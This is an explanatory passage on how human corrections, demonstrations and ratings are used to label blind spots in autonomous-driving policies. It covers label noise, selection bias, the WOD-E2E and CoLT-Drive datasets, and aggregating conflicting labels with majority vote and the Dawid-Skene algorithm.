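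Developers could measure this weakness with little effort by leaving one kind of failure, such as red-light violations, out of the training data and checking whether the predictor still warns of it. Liang and colleagues tested on new routes but with the same kinds of failure as in training, so their results don't show whether a predictor can warn of a new kind. Park and colleagues come closer with robot arms, where they leave whole tasks out of training and test the detector on those.

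## Human corrections, demonstrations and ratings as labels

People in the car, or watching a recording of the drive later, can see an ambulance that the simulator left out. Their judgments can reveal failures that a predictor trained only in the simulator would never learn to predict. Researchers turn each judgment into a label, 1 if the policy's action was unacceptable and 0 if it was acceptable. How reliable the label is depends on how the person gave the judgment.

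### One stretch of road, labelled in different ways

Suppose the policy trained in the simulator without emergency vehicles drives down a city street. A big white delivery van follows the car for a while and turns off. Further on, a cyclist rides near the kerb. Then an ambulance comes up behind the car, and the policy observes it as another big white vehicle.

To collect corrections, a supervisor sits in the car while the policy drives. The supervisor doesn't intervene when the policy keeps driving with a van behind it or slows down behind a cyclist, so both moments are labeled 0. When the policy also keeps driving with an ambulance behind it, the supervisor takes the wheel and pulls over, so that moment is labeled 1.

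To collect a demonstration, a person drives while the policy only computes what it would have done. Suppose the person moves out and passes a cyclist where the policy would have slowed down. That moment gets the label 1 because the two actions differ, even though either was fine.

For ratings, a reviewer later watches the recording with the policy's planned path drawn on it and scores the path from 0 to 10. A cutoff turns the score into a label. The scores below are invented, and any path scoring under 6 is labeled unacceptable.

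| Moment | Policy's action | Person's action | Correction | Demonstration | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van behind | Drive on | Drive on | 0 | 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Cyclist ahead | Slow down | Move out and pass | 0 | 1 | 9 → 0 |
| Ambulance behind | Drive on | Pull over | 1 | 1 | 3 → 1 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also describe reviewed demonstrations, in which the person reviews every mismatch and judges the policy's action directly. A review would change the cyclist's label to 0. Corrections take more effort than demonstrations because someone has to watch the policy the whole time instead of just driving normally.

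### Why labels for the same observation conflict

The van and the ambulance produce the same observation, but it is labeled 0 with the van and 1 with the ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. A single 1 from a correction proves that the observation is a blind spot, but even many 0s can't rule one out, because an ambulance may not have come up behind the car yet.

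The cyclist case is an example of action mismatch noise, which affects only labels made by comparing two actions. This noise makes safe observations look like blind spots, so a risk map trained on such labels might trigger requests for help near every cyclist.

The amount of mismatch noise depends on how strict the judge is. If only the best action is acceptable and the demonstrator always takes it, a mismatch is strong evidence that the policy was wrong. If the judge is lenient and accepts most actions, most mismatches are harmless.

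In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,275 combinations of a driving scene and an action as "unsafe", "safe" or "reasonable". "Unsafe" meant a likely collision, rule violation or hazard. "Safe" meant legal and physically safe, but not what a reasonable driver would choose, and "reasonable" meant safe and likely to be chosen. Comparing these actions with a demonstration would count many of the "safe" ones as mistakes. The paper gives no figures on how often the labellers agreed.

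Patrikar and colleagues used the labels to test GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, as a judge. It classified 37% of the reasonable actions as unsafe. When they also gave it descriptions of similar crashes and normal drives, the share of reasonable actions it identified correctly rose from 24% to 53%, but the share of unsafe actions fell from 72% to 50%, so neither version would have been a good replacement for human judges.

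### Labels stop short of the danger

Labels from a drive cover only the situations the car got into, and careful people keep cars out of the worst ones. Because of this selection bias, the labelled situations are a different mix from those the policy would meet if it drove alone.

In Catcher, a good player moves away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain almost no observations with the paddle underneath one. Corrections include observations closer to the fruit, because the policy is in control and heads for it until the supervisor steers it away. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The version that stands in for the real world has copper pipes that the bird must approach low, and the policy can't observe what a pipe is made of. Demonstrations show the bird flying low, and corrections show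 it a little higher until the supervisor brings it down, but neither covers the region high up in front of a copper pipe, where the game deducts 100 points.

On the city street, selection bias could make the map wrong where errors matter most. Delivery vans sometimes follow 5 metres behind, and the supervisor allows it, so "big white vehicle, very close" gets many 0 labels. Ambulances never get that close during data collection, because the supervisor pulls over when they are still 50 metres away. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that a big white vehicle is risky at a distance and safe right behind the car.

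Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the missing situations were the problem. In Catcher, they let the policy continue after each mistake and kept recording labels without steering it away. The resulting model was much better at deciding when to ask for help. Collecting data this way on a road would be unsafe, so they also tried filling in labels for unvisited states.

Combining demonstrations with corrections also helps. In Catcher, F1 on the labelled states improved considerably as the researchers added more corrections to an initial 250 demonstration labels.

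### Late corrections

The supervisor in these experiments reacts instantly. A real one might need a second or two to notice the ambulance, decide that the policy isn't going to yield, and take the wheel. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres during a 1.5-second delay. If the system records ten observations a second, 15 of them fall between the policy's mistake and the correction. All 15 are labelled 0, and only the observation recorded when the supervisor takes the wheel is labelled 1.

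Late corrections undermine the main advantage of this kind of label. A label of 1 proves a blind spot only if it is attached to the right observation, and a late correction can attach it to a safe one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest working out which earlier action the person most probably meant, but they leave this to future work. Moving every correction back by a fixed time would be a crude fix, because supervisors react faster when they expect trouble than after an uneventful hour.

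### The comparison in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways of collecting labels in the game Catcher. A program that knew the value of every action, rather than people, supplied all the corrections, demonstrations and judgments.

Two of the five methods avoid selection bias by placing the game in randomly chosen states and labelling the policy's action there. The simulated human judges the action directly in one method and only compares it with its own action in the other. The table gives the classifier's F1 on states for which it had received no labels.

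| Feedback | Strict simulated human | Lenient simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, not reviewed | 0.477 | 0.274 |

Where the labels were collected has the largest effect. Reviewed demonstrations use the same direct judgments as the first row and differ only in which states are labeled, but F1 drops from 0.994 to 0.453.

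Corrections do no better than demonstrations when the simulated human supervisor is strict, but far better when the supervisor is lenient. A strict supervisor steps in as soon as the policy departs from the best action, so the corrected run goes through much the same states as a demonstration. A lenient supervisor waits until the paddle is in real danger, which lets the policy reach more informative states. Random sampling does worse with a lenient supervisor because there are fewer blind spots to learn from.

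Reviewing the demonstrations gave worse results, even though the review removed wrong labels. In the lenient case, F1 fell from 0.274 to 0.152. The demonstrator had avoided bad fruit, so once the review had cleared the harmless mismatches, hardly any 1s (blind-spot labels) were left. The classifier then had few examples of blind spots and underestimated how common they were. Without the review, many of the 1s were wrong, but they kept the classifier from treating nearly everything as safe.

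The first two rows are a benchmark that a car company couldn't reproduce. Nobody can put a real car into randomly chosen traffic situations, including dangerous ones. A simulator can, but it is no use if it lacks the ambulance. The exact scores also depend on a game with three input numbers and one kind of hidden danger. The more general finding is that accurate labels don't make up for labelling the wrong situations.

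### Ratings of recorded driving

People supplied the labels in Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as animals on the road, construction zones and emergency vehicles. Situations like these make up less than 0.03% of the miles that Waymo searched.

A rater first watches the whole recording and picks the critical moment, when the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. The rater can pause and go back, so slow reflexes don't matter. But policies tested on the dataset also receive the car's recent motion, which may reveal part of the answer if the car has already started to brake.

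A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds. Software narrows these down, usually to fewer than 12, and the rater chooses three, at least one of which must be good. This partly addresses selection bias, because raters can judge a bad path that nobody drove. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several problems occur together.

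Under these rules, a path with one safety problem and no other faults scores 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Driving on in front of the ambulance would lose 2 points for legality and 2 for reaction time, leaving 6 unless the rater deducts more. Anyone who labels paths by applying a cutoff to these totals could therefore mark an unsafe path as acceptable. Keeping the safety judgment separate from the total would solve this.

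Raters can also see what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it may make them too lenient toward risky driving that happened to end safely. For example, driving past a parked truck at full speed looks harmless in a recording if the pedestrian behind it never stepped out.

To score a new policy, Waymo compares its planned path with the three rated ones, three and five seconds ahead. For a rated path with score $s$, the policy earns

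$$s\times 0.1^{\max(0,\,d-1)},\qquad d=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{lng}}{\tau_{lng}},\frac{\Delta_{lat}}{\tau_{lat}}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{lng}$ and $\Delta_{lat}$ are the distances between the two paths along the road and across it, and $\tau_{lng}$ and $\tau_{lat}$ are the distances allowed. At about 40 km/h or more, the policy may be 4 metres off along the road and 1 metre off to the side after three seconds, or 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. The allowances shrink at lower speeds. The Rater Feedback Score takes the best result among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

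Suppose a policy driving at 50 km/h plans to be 6 metres behind a path rated 10 after three seconds and 7 metres behind it after five, and no other rated path is close. The 6-metre gap is 1.5 times the allowance at three seconds, so the policy scores $10\times 0.1^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, at that point. The 7-metre gap is within the allowance at five seconds, so the policy scores the full 10 there. The average is 6.6.

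Because the minimum score is 4, a policy can get a 4 either by copying a path rated 1 or by choosing a sensible path unlike any of the three rated paths. A 4 may therefore mean that people judged the path to be dangerous, or that nobody judged it at all.

Waymo ranks the entries in its public challenge by this rater score, averaged over 11 types of situation. Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between the rater score and the average distance from the recorded path. One entry had one of the smallest average distances but a much lower rater score than most.

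In the supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), the researchers checked the ratings in a closed-loop simulation. They made a simulated car follow rated paths while the other road users reacted, and measured collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar outcomes. The path with the highest rater score was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recorded one. This is good evidence for the ratings, but weaker evidence for the scores of new policies, whose paths usually lie between the rated ones.

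### Checking the scores against added threats

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) tested the rater scores against a simpler question. Annotators saw the path the car had actually taken and the path a policy had planned, then answered whether the planned path added any threat, with "not sure" as a third option. The researchers used 151 scenes from Waymo's validation set, after removing those with an obviously uncertain future, a trivial solution or camera errors. They treated the recorded path as expert driving, although Waymo's software was driving in some of the company's recordings.

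These are the results for three policies after human review. VMA is the team's own policy, and the team rebuilt Poutine because its developers had not released the code.

| Policy | Average distance from recorded path | Any added threat | Collision threat | Low-quality driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 29% |

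Poutine stayed closest to the recorded paths and added threats most often. However, annotators were instructed to count any unnecessary manoeuvre or possible future hazard as a threat, and low-quality driving is the most common category. The collision column is a better guide to how often the plans were dangerous.

When Sun and colleagues sorted the plans by rater score, 40% of those in the highest group still had an added threat. Their three examples each scored a perfect 10. In one, the policy doesn't yield to a cyclist, and neither does the path that Waymo's rater had given a 10, so the people in the two studies disagreed about the same behaviour. In another, the policy heads for the edge of the road during a left turn. The rated path was fine, but the distance formula works badly on sharp bends, so the policy's plan still scored a 10. Waymo's simulation test couldn't have found this second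 kind of fault, because the simulated car followed the rated paths exactly.

Sun and colleagues also argue that their threat label is better at identifying scenes that are hard for every policy. Of the 63 scenes it flagged for RAP, it also flagged 46 (73%) for Poutine. For the worst tenth of scenes by rater score, the overlap was only 25%. This comparison is unfair to the rater score because the threat label flagged far more scenes. It flagged 80 of the 151 scenes for Poutine, so chance alone would give an overlap of 53%. For the worst half of scenes by rater score, the overlap is 70%, against about 50% by chance, so the two labels are roughly equal on this measure.

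The yes-or-no question typically took about five seconds to answer, but it was not easy. Five people labelled Poutine's plans, three of them researchers on the project. The two outsiders were less consistent, partly because they found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a line drawn on an image. Only one researcher knew the full list of 32 threats, and the other two were at first nearly as inconsistent as the outsiders. Those two researchers improved after the team added more worked examples to the instructions.

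After this calibration, and leaving out the "not sure" answers, the three researchers' labels coincided in 79.3% of scenes. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71. It is defined as

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from guessing. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A value of 0.71 is respectable, but it comes from people who worked on the project together. The outsiders never received the same training, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary annotators could match it.

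Some of the remaining disagreements were about the facts of the scene. Annotators who took a street to be one-way saw no harm in a drift to the left. In another scene, some overlooked a small drift towards traffic cones because they hadn't zoomed in. Other disagreements reflected how cautious each annotator was, and looking more closely would not resolve those.

Dropping the disputed scenes makes the labels look better than they are. A small AI model trained on the threat labels reached 100% accuracy on held-out scenes after the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed, but a car has to drive through the disputed scenes too.

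### Marking every acceptable action

Researchers can ask people for every action they would accept, instead of comparing the policy with one good driver. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,536 images in *CoLT-Drive*. They used an image generator to insert 50 kinds of unusual object, such as a dog, a fallen ladder or a plastic bag, into 29 ordinary driving scenes. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five choices about speed (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) with one of five about position (keep lane, nudge left or right, or change lane left or right).

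If a dog is on the left of the lane, nudging right is acceptable and nudging left isn't, but if the dog is in the middle, either direction is acceptable. If $\mathcal P(s)$ is the set of acceptable pairs in situation $s$, the label for action $a$ is 0 if $a$ is in $\mathcal P(s)$ and 1 if it isn't. In the earlier example, the set for the cyclist would include both slowing down and moving out to pass, which removes the false 1. The label also works for any policy, whereas a correction applies only to the action that one policy took.

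Three annotators independently labelled the 1,768 images that still contained the surrounding traffic. They gave exactly the same set of pairs for 78.5% of them. Tang and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Their version gives partial credit for sets that overlap. Suppose one annotator accepts only slowing down in the lane, and another also accepts slowing down and nudging right. The sets share one of two pairs, which gives 1/2, and the measure multiplies this by 2/3 because one set contains the other. The similarity is 1/3, whereas requiring an exact match would give 0.

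| Type of object | Images with any disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Solid objects | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazards | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockages | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless objects | 16.3% | 0.771 |
| All | 21.5% | 0.825 |

Road hazards such as potholes and oil spills were the hardest, because careful driving in the lane, steering around the hazard and stopping can all be defensible. Tang and colleagues had the annotators settle all 380 disagreements by discussing each pair. Combining the sets would have let in any action that one careless annotator accepted, while keeping only the pairs that all three had marked would have thrown out safe actions and brought back some of the mismatch noise.

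The agreement may be somewhat inflated. Before the human review, a set of rules proposed acceptable actions for each kind of object and position, and it is unclear from the paper whether the annotators saw these proposals, though they knew what each object was and where it stood. The final sets are also small, averaging 1.3 to 1.7 pairs depending on the type of object. For every type except harmless objects, the median is one pair, so the annotators accepted only one action in at least half of those images.

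Coarse action labels also hide some of the difficulty, because "slow down" covers both light braking and an emergency stop. Tang and colleagues label only the immediate response to a single image, and caution against treating a high score as evidence of safe driving.

Listing every acceptable action removes the mismatch problem, but one observation can still correspond to several situations. Two of the objects, a pothole and a dark stain on the road, look alike. The acceptable response to the pothole is to slow down and steer around it, while the acceptable response to the stain is to keep going. If both produce the same observation for a policy, no single action is acceptable for both, so the observation is a blind spot whatever the policy does. The labels for that observation will conflict even if the annotators agree completely about both images.

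## Combining conflicting labels

When an observation has both 0 and 1 labels, a developer needs to combine them into a single estimate of whether it is a blind spot. This step is called label aggregation, and most methods for it come from crowdsourcing and medicine, where several people label the same item and some of them get it wrong.

### Majority vote

The simplest method is to take the more common label. In an example from MIT CSAIL, a policy acts acceptably nine times out of ten in what it observes as the same situation, and unacceptably the one time the vehicle is an ambulance. A majority vote would label that observation safe, although one accurate "unacceptable" label is enough to prove a blind spot.

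Collecting more labels makes the majority vote less likely to identify the blind spot. If one in ten of the big white vehicles is an ambulance and every label is accurate, a single label identifies the blind spot 10% of the time, a vote among three labels 2.8% of the time, and a vote among eleven about 0.03%.

A majority vote normally becomes more accurate as voters are added, because each voter is right more often than not. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one class is rare, as with defects in an industrial inspection, voters must average more than 50% accuracy on each class separately. If some people spot a defect 80% of the time and the rest always miss it, the first group must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd, or a large vote will miss the defect too. The vote can still have high overall accuracy, because nearly all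 the items are sound.

Better raters wouldn't remove the conflict in the ambulance example. Nine of the ten vehicles are vans, so even a perfect supervisor would label those nine 0 and the ambulance 1.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use an algorithm from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often doctors make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the right answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse the original data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. In these data, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart.

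Neither the true ratings nor the doctors' error rates are known, so the algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true ratings. It uses that guess to estimate each doctor's error rates, uses the error rates to work out the most probable true ratings, and repeats the two steps.

Suppose there are $N$ observations. Observation $i$ has $n_i$ labels, of which $k_i$ are 1s, and $T_i$ is the current estimate of the probability that the observation is a blind spot.

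1. Start with the share of 1s, $T_i=k_i/n_i$.
2. Treat these values as correct and estimate three numbers: the prior $\pi$, which is the share of observations that are blind spots, the rate $b$ at which blind spots receive a 1, and the rate $a$ at which safe observations receive a 1:

$$\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_i,\qquad b=\frac{\sum_i T_i k_i}{\sum_i T_i n_i},\qquad a=\frac{\sum_i (1-T_i)k_i}{\sum_i (1-T_i)n_i}.$$

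3. Treat those three numbers as correct and recalculate each probability with Bayes' rule:

$$T_i=\frac{\pi\, b^{k_i}(1-b)^{n_i-k_i}}{\pi\, b^{k_i}(1-b)^{n_i-k_i}+(1-\pi)\,a^{k_i}(1-a)^{n_i-k_i}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, four observations have ten labels each. Two have no 1s, one has a single 1 and one has six. The start values are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the prior is $0.7/4$, or 17.5%. The rate for blind spots is $b=(0.1\times 1+0.6\times 6)/(0.1\times 10+0.6\times 10)$, or 53%, and the same calculation for safe observations gives $a=10\%$.

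| 1s out of 10 labels | Start value | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two observations) | 0% | 0.03% | below 0.03% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 60% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An observation labeled 0 nine times and 1 once is classified as safe, just as it would be by majority vote. The estimates fit the data well if safe observations sometimes receive a 1 by mistake. But if the labels came from accurate corrections, classifying this observation as safe is wrong.

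Ramakrishnan and colleagues depart from the original use in two ways. They pool all the labels as if one rater had produced them, which Pullin and colleagues call the homogeneous version of the model. More importantly, their labels conflict for a different reason. When two anaesthetists gave the same patient different ratings, at least one was mistaken, but a 0 for the van and a 1 for the ambulance can both be correct. The rate $b$ then measures how often the danger is present when the policy receives the observation, which depends on traffic and has little to do with the supervisor's skill.

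### Nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable

Corrections and reviewed demonstrations are direct judgments of the policy's action, so a safe observation should never receive a 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore set $a$ to zero for these labels. Then, if $k_i$ is at least 1, the second term in the formula's denominator is zero, so the probability of a blind spot is exactly 1, regardless of the prior or the number of 0s.

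Unreviewed demonstrations also produce 1s for harmless differences between the person and the policy, so $a$ has to be estimated. The table gives the result for nine 0s and one 1, assuming a prior of 10% and that 30% of the labels for blind spots are 1s.

| Safe observations receive a 1 | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1% of the time | 13% |
| 15% of the time | 4% |

In the last row, each 1 doubles the odds of a blind spot, because $0.30/0.15=2$. Each 0 multiplies the odds by $0.70/0.85$, or about 0.82, so nine of them multiply the odds by about 0.17, which more than cancels the doubling. The observation therefore looks safer than it did before anyone labelled it.

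The middle row is a concern for anyone who plans to use real corrections. If in only 1% of safe cases supervisors take the wheel by mistake, or so late that the 1 is assigned to the wrong observation, the correct probability is 13%. The algorithm would still return 100%, because it assumes that $a$ is zero. This error may be acceptable, since it leads to an unnecessary warning rather than a missed danger.

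With one pair of rates for all labels, the algorithm is equivalent to a vote with an adjustable cutoff. At rates of 15% and 30% and a prior of 10%, an observation with ten labels is probably a blind spot if at least five of them are 1s, which is almost the same as a majority vote. With 100 labels the cutoff is 25, so the advantage over voting grows with the number of labels per observation.

### Ten acceptable labels and no complaint

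Now suppose an observation has ten 0s and no 1s, the prior is again 10%, and the labels are accurate corrections. If the danger is present in one of every 1,000 encounters, the probability of a blind spot becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.999^{10}}{0.1\times 0.999^{10}+0.9}\approx 9.9\%.$$

Ten clean encounters provide almost no evidence about a danger this rare. The developer needs about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because $0.999^{3000}$ is roughly 0.05. If all 3,000 labels are 0s, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

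The algorithm would give the ten labels more weight than this, because it estimates a single $b$ for all blind spots. If most of the blind spots in the data are common ones that receive a 1 in 30% of encounters, it applies that 30% everywhere, and ten 0s lower the probability from 10% to 0.3%. For the one-in-1,000 danger, the probability should have stayed at 9.9%. Aggregation can easily give false assurance in this way, and nothing in the output distinguishes the rare danger from the common ones.

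### The comparison in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote and with no aggregation, which gives the classifier every label as a separate example. They used the fruit-catching game and labels made by comparing the policy's action with a simulated human's. They ran each experiment 25 times with different numbers of labels.

When the labels came from randomly chosen states, Dawid-Skene did much better than majority voting or no aggregation, whether the simulated human was strict or lenient. Majority voting labeled most observations safe because 0s were much more common. Without aggregation, the classifier started from a poor estimate of how many observations were blind spots.

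Demonstrations lowered the scores of all three methods. With a strict simulated human, Dawid-Skene still compared well with the other two. With a lenient one, it only equalled the majority vote, though both did much better than no aggregation. Many safe observations were labelled 1 because of harmless mismatches, and the algorithm could not distinguish these labels from correct 1s.

F1 for the classifier trained on Dawid-Skene's output, measured on observations that had labels, shows how large the differences were:

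| Source of labels | Strict simulated human | Lenient simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.837 |
| Demonstrations, not reviewed | 0.487 | 0.209 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.084 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.636 |

The scores in the first row are close to perfect under the strict human, so the algorithm can work when it is given suitable labels. The scores are much lower for the labels that people could collect on a road.

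The comparison covers only labels with mismatch noise, where the researchers expected the algorithm to help most. For corrections, the obvious baseline is a rule that flags every observation with at least one 1. With $a$ fixed at zero, Dawid-Skene flags those same observations, so any advantage would have to come from its estimates for observations with only 0s. A vote with a cutoff below one half, such as 20%, would also have been a useful baseline.

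### Why flawless demonstrations gave worse results

In those tests the demonstrator always took the best action. Ramakrishnan and colleagues later tried one that picked at random among all the acceptable actions. With 50,000 labels, the share of observations that Dawid-Skene sorted correctly rose from 0.477, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.929. It rose even though the random choices produced more harmless mismatches, which should have made the labels harder to use.

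This happened because the safe observations in Catcher came in two kinds. On the left half of the screen, which works as in training, the policy always matches a flawless demonstrator, so these observations never receive a 1. Some observations on the right half are also safe, but there the policy sometimes makes an acceptable move that differs from the best one, so they receive both 0s and 1s, as blind spots do. The algorithm has to divide the observations into two groups, and it separated those with no mismatches from the rest.

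Some invented numbers show why. Each observation here has 100 labels.

| Kind of observation | Number | Share of 1s, flawless demonstrator | Share of 1s, acceptable demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, left half | 50 | 0% | 30% |
| Safe, right half | 30 | 20% | 30% |
| Blind spot | 20 | 40% | 60% |

With the flawless demonstrator, putting all the safe observations in one group gives that group an average of 7.5% 1s. At that rate, each of the 50 observations on the left would have only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of receiving 100 labels without a 1. A group at 0% and another at 28% fit the labels far better, so the algorithm chooses that division and treats the 30 safe observations on the right as blind spots. With the acceptable demonstrator, the two kinds of safe observation have similar labels, and only the blind spots differ.

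The improvement required many labels. With few labels, the acceptable demonstrator gave lower accuracy than the flawless one because the rates for safe observations and blind spots were still hard to tell apart. The algorithm also underestimated the prior from these labels, which affects how often the finished risk map raises an alarm.

A flawed policy caused a different problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues stopped its training early, so in many safe states it always chose a slightly worse move, while the flawless demonstrator always chose the best one. The observations from those states received only labels of 1. The algorithm separated observations with only 1s from all others, and its accuracy was 0.388. When the policy and the demonstrator were both imperfect, accuracy was 0.944.

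Allowing a third group might be a more practical remedy than asking drivers to drive less well. A person would check a few examples from each group to decide which groups are safe. Pullin and colleagues note that related models infer the number of groups from the data, whereas Dawid-Skene fixes it at the number of possible labels. More groups would also require more labels per observation.

### Labels that repeat the same evidence

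Dawid-Skene multiplies the probabilities of the separate labels, which is valid only if the labels are independent given the true class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption, and a simplification that has proved very useful. The assumption fails when raters' mistakes are correlated. If three supervisors each overlook a hazard 10% of the time, all three overlook it in 1 of 1,000 cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 100 of 1,000 when their mistakes always have the same cause, such as glare in the recording.

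Much of the recent research on combining conflicting labels concerns AI models that label data in place of people. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example of three AI judges, two of which share training data and tend to make the same errors. The Dawid-Skene method fails here even when given each judge's correct error rates, because it counts agreement between the two similar judges as two pieces of evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about larger panels of judges. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if nothing is assumed about how errors depend on each other, the labels determine only a range of possible answers.

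Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated labels are worth. They had seven language models judge whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times for each item, and compared the results with human labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels for the same item, $n$ labels carry as much information as

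$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten labels were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. A two-group model of the kind used for blind spots, fitted as if the labels were independent, gave 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers. None of the 42 intervals contained the true rate.

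Driving data can have the same problem without any AI labeller. If a van follows the car for a minute and the supervisor stays silent, a system that makes ten observations a second records 600 labels of 0. All of them describe the same van, and with a correlation of 0.9 they carry only as much information as 1.1 independent labels. The 3,000 encounters needed for the rare danger therefore have to be with 3,000 separate vehicles, rather than 3,000 frames, which the system would record in five minutes.

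Zhang and Martinez let each item have its own rate, drawn from a distribution around the average for its class. On the same half of the benchmark, 90% of the new intervals contained the true value. Singer and colleagues similarly give each item its own difficulty within its class, and their model consistently found the largest share of the rare class across 33 crowdsourcing datasets. Both models were built for other kinds of labels, but they suit blind spots fairly well because they would allow one observation to correspond to an ambulance far more often than another.

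### Too few labels and more than one solution

With only one label per observation, the algorithm can't work even in principle, because the data consist of a single number, the overall share of 1s. A share of 10% could mean that 10% of observations are blind spots that always receive a 1, or that half are blind spots that receive a 1 in 20% of cases. Zhang and Martinez give the minimum as three independent labels per item, because there are three unknowns ($\pi$, $a$ and $b$). If the correlation between labels is also unknown, the minimum rises to five for almost all values of the unknowns. Fixing $a$ at zero removes one unknown, so two accurate corrections per observation would be enough.

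Most observations on a road would have only one label, because an exact list of positions and speeds almost never recurs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar observations before aggregating their labels, but leave this to future work. The groups would need to be narrow enough to separate safe observations from blind spots, yet broad enough to contain enough labels to aggregate.

The answer can be inaccurate even when there are enough labels to make it unique. In Zhang and Martinez's tests, how well the model recovered the true classes depended almost entirely on the gap between the rates for the two classes, here $b-a$. When the gap was small, adding some items with known answers improved the estimate of the prior but not the classification of individual items. For the one-in-1,000 danger, the gap is at most 0.1 percentage points, so expert checks on a sample of observations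 would help to estimate how many blind spots exist but not to identify them.

Two solutions always fit the labels equally well, even when there are plenty of labels. A prior of 10% with rates of 15% for safe observations and 30% for blind spots predicts exactly the same labels as a prior of 90% with the two rates swapped. The second solution only switches the names of the groups, but it changes the nine-to-one observation's probability of being a blind spot from 4% to 96%. Requiring blind spots to receive more 1s than safe observations removes this ambiguity. That requirement wouldn't help in the invented Catcher example, because the wrong division into groups fits the labels better.

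Dawid and Skene described their procedure as a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting values. However, *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out that in 1979 nobody had established whether the procedure would converge or whether the labels determined a unique solution. Later work proved uniqueness under certain conditions.

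The procedure also often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin and colleagues found in both the original anaesthetists' data and their own analysis. If $a$ is estimated as 0 by accident, a single mistaken 1 makes a safe observation look like a certain blind spot. It is worse if $b$ is estimated as 1, because a single 0 then rules out a blind spot completely. Pullin and colleagues' software keeps the rates away from 0 and 1 when there is little data by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary earlier ratings per class, 60% of them correct.

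### Disagreement about what is acceptable

Everything so far assumes that each observation has a true class. Pullin and colleagues note that the model estimates the true class only to the extent that such a class is meaningful. Two supervisors can agree that the gap to a cyclist was one metre and still disagree about whether passing was acceptable.

The full Dawid-Skene model, which estimates separate error rates for each rater, would treat this disagreement as a difference in accuracy. If three supervisors out of ten object to one-metre gaps, the best-fitting solution will probably classify the gaps as safe and assign those three high false-alarm rates, which reduces the weight of their objections elsewhere. If the company's own standard is 1.5 metres, it would be discounting the three people who apply that standard correctly. In the pooled version, the same objections raise $a$, which weakens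 every 1 in the data, including those for ambulances.

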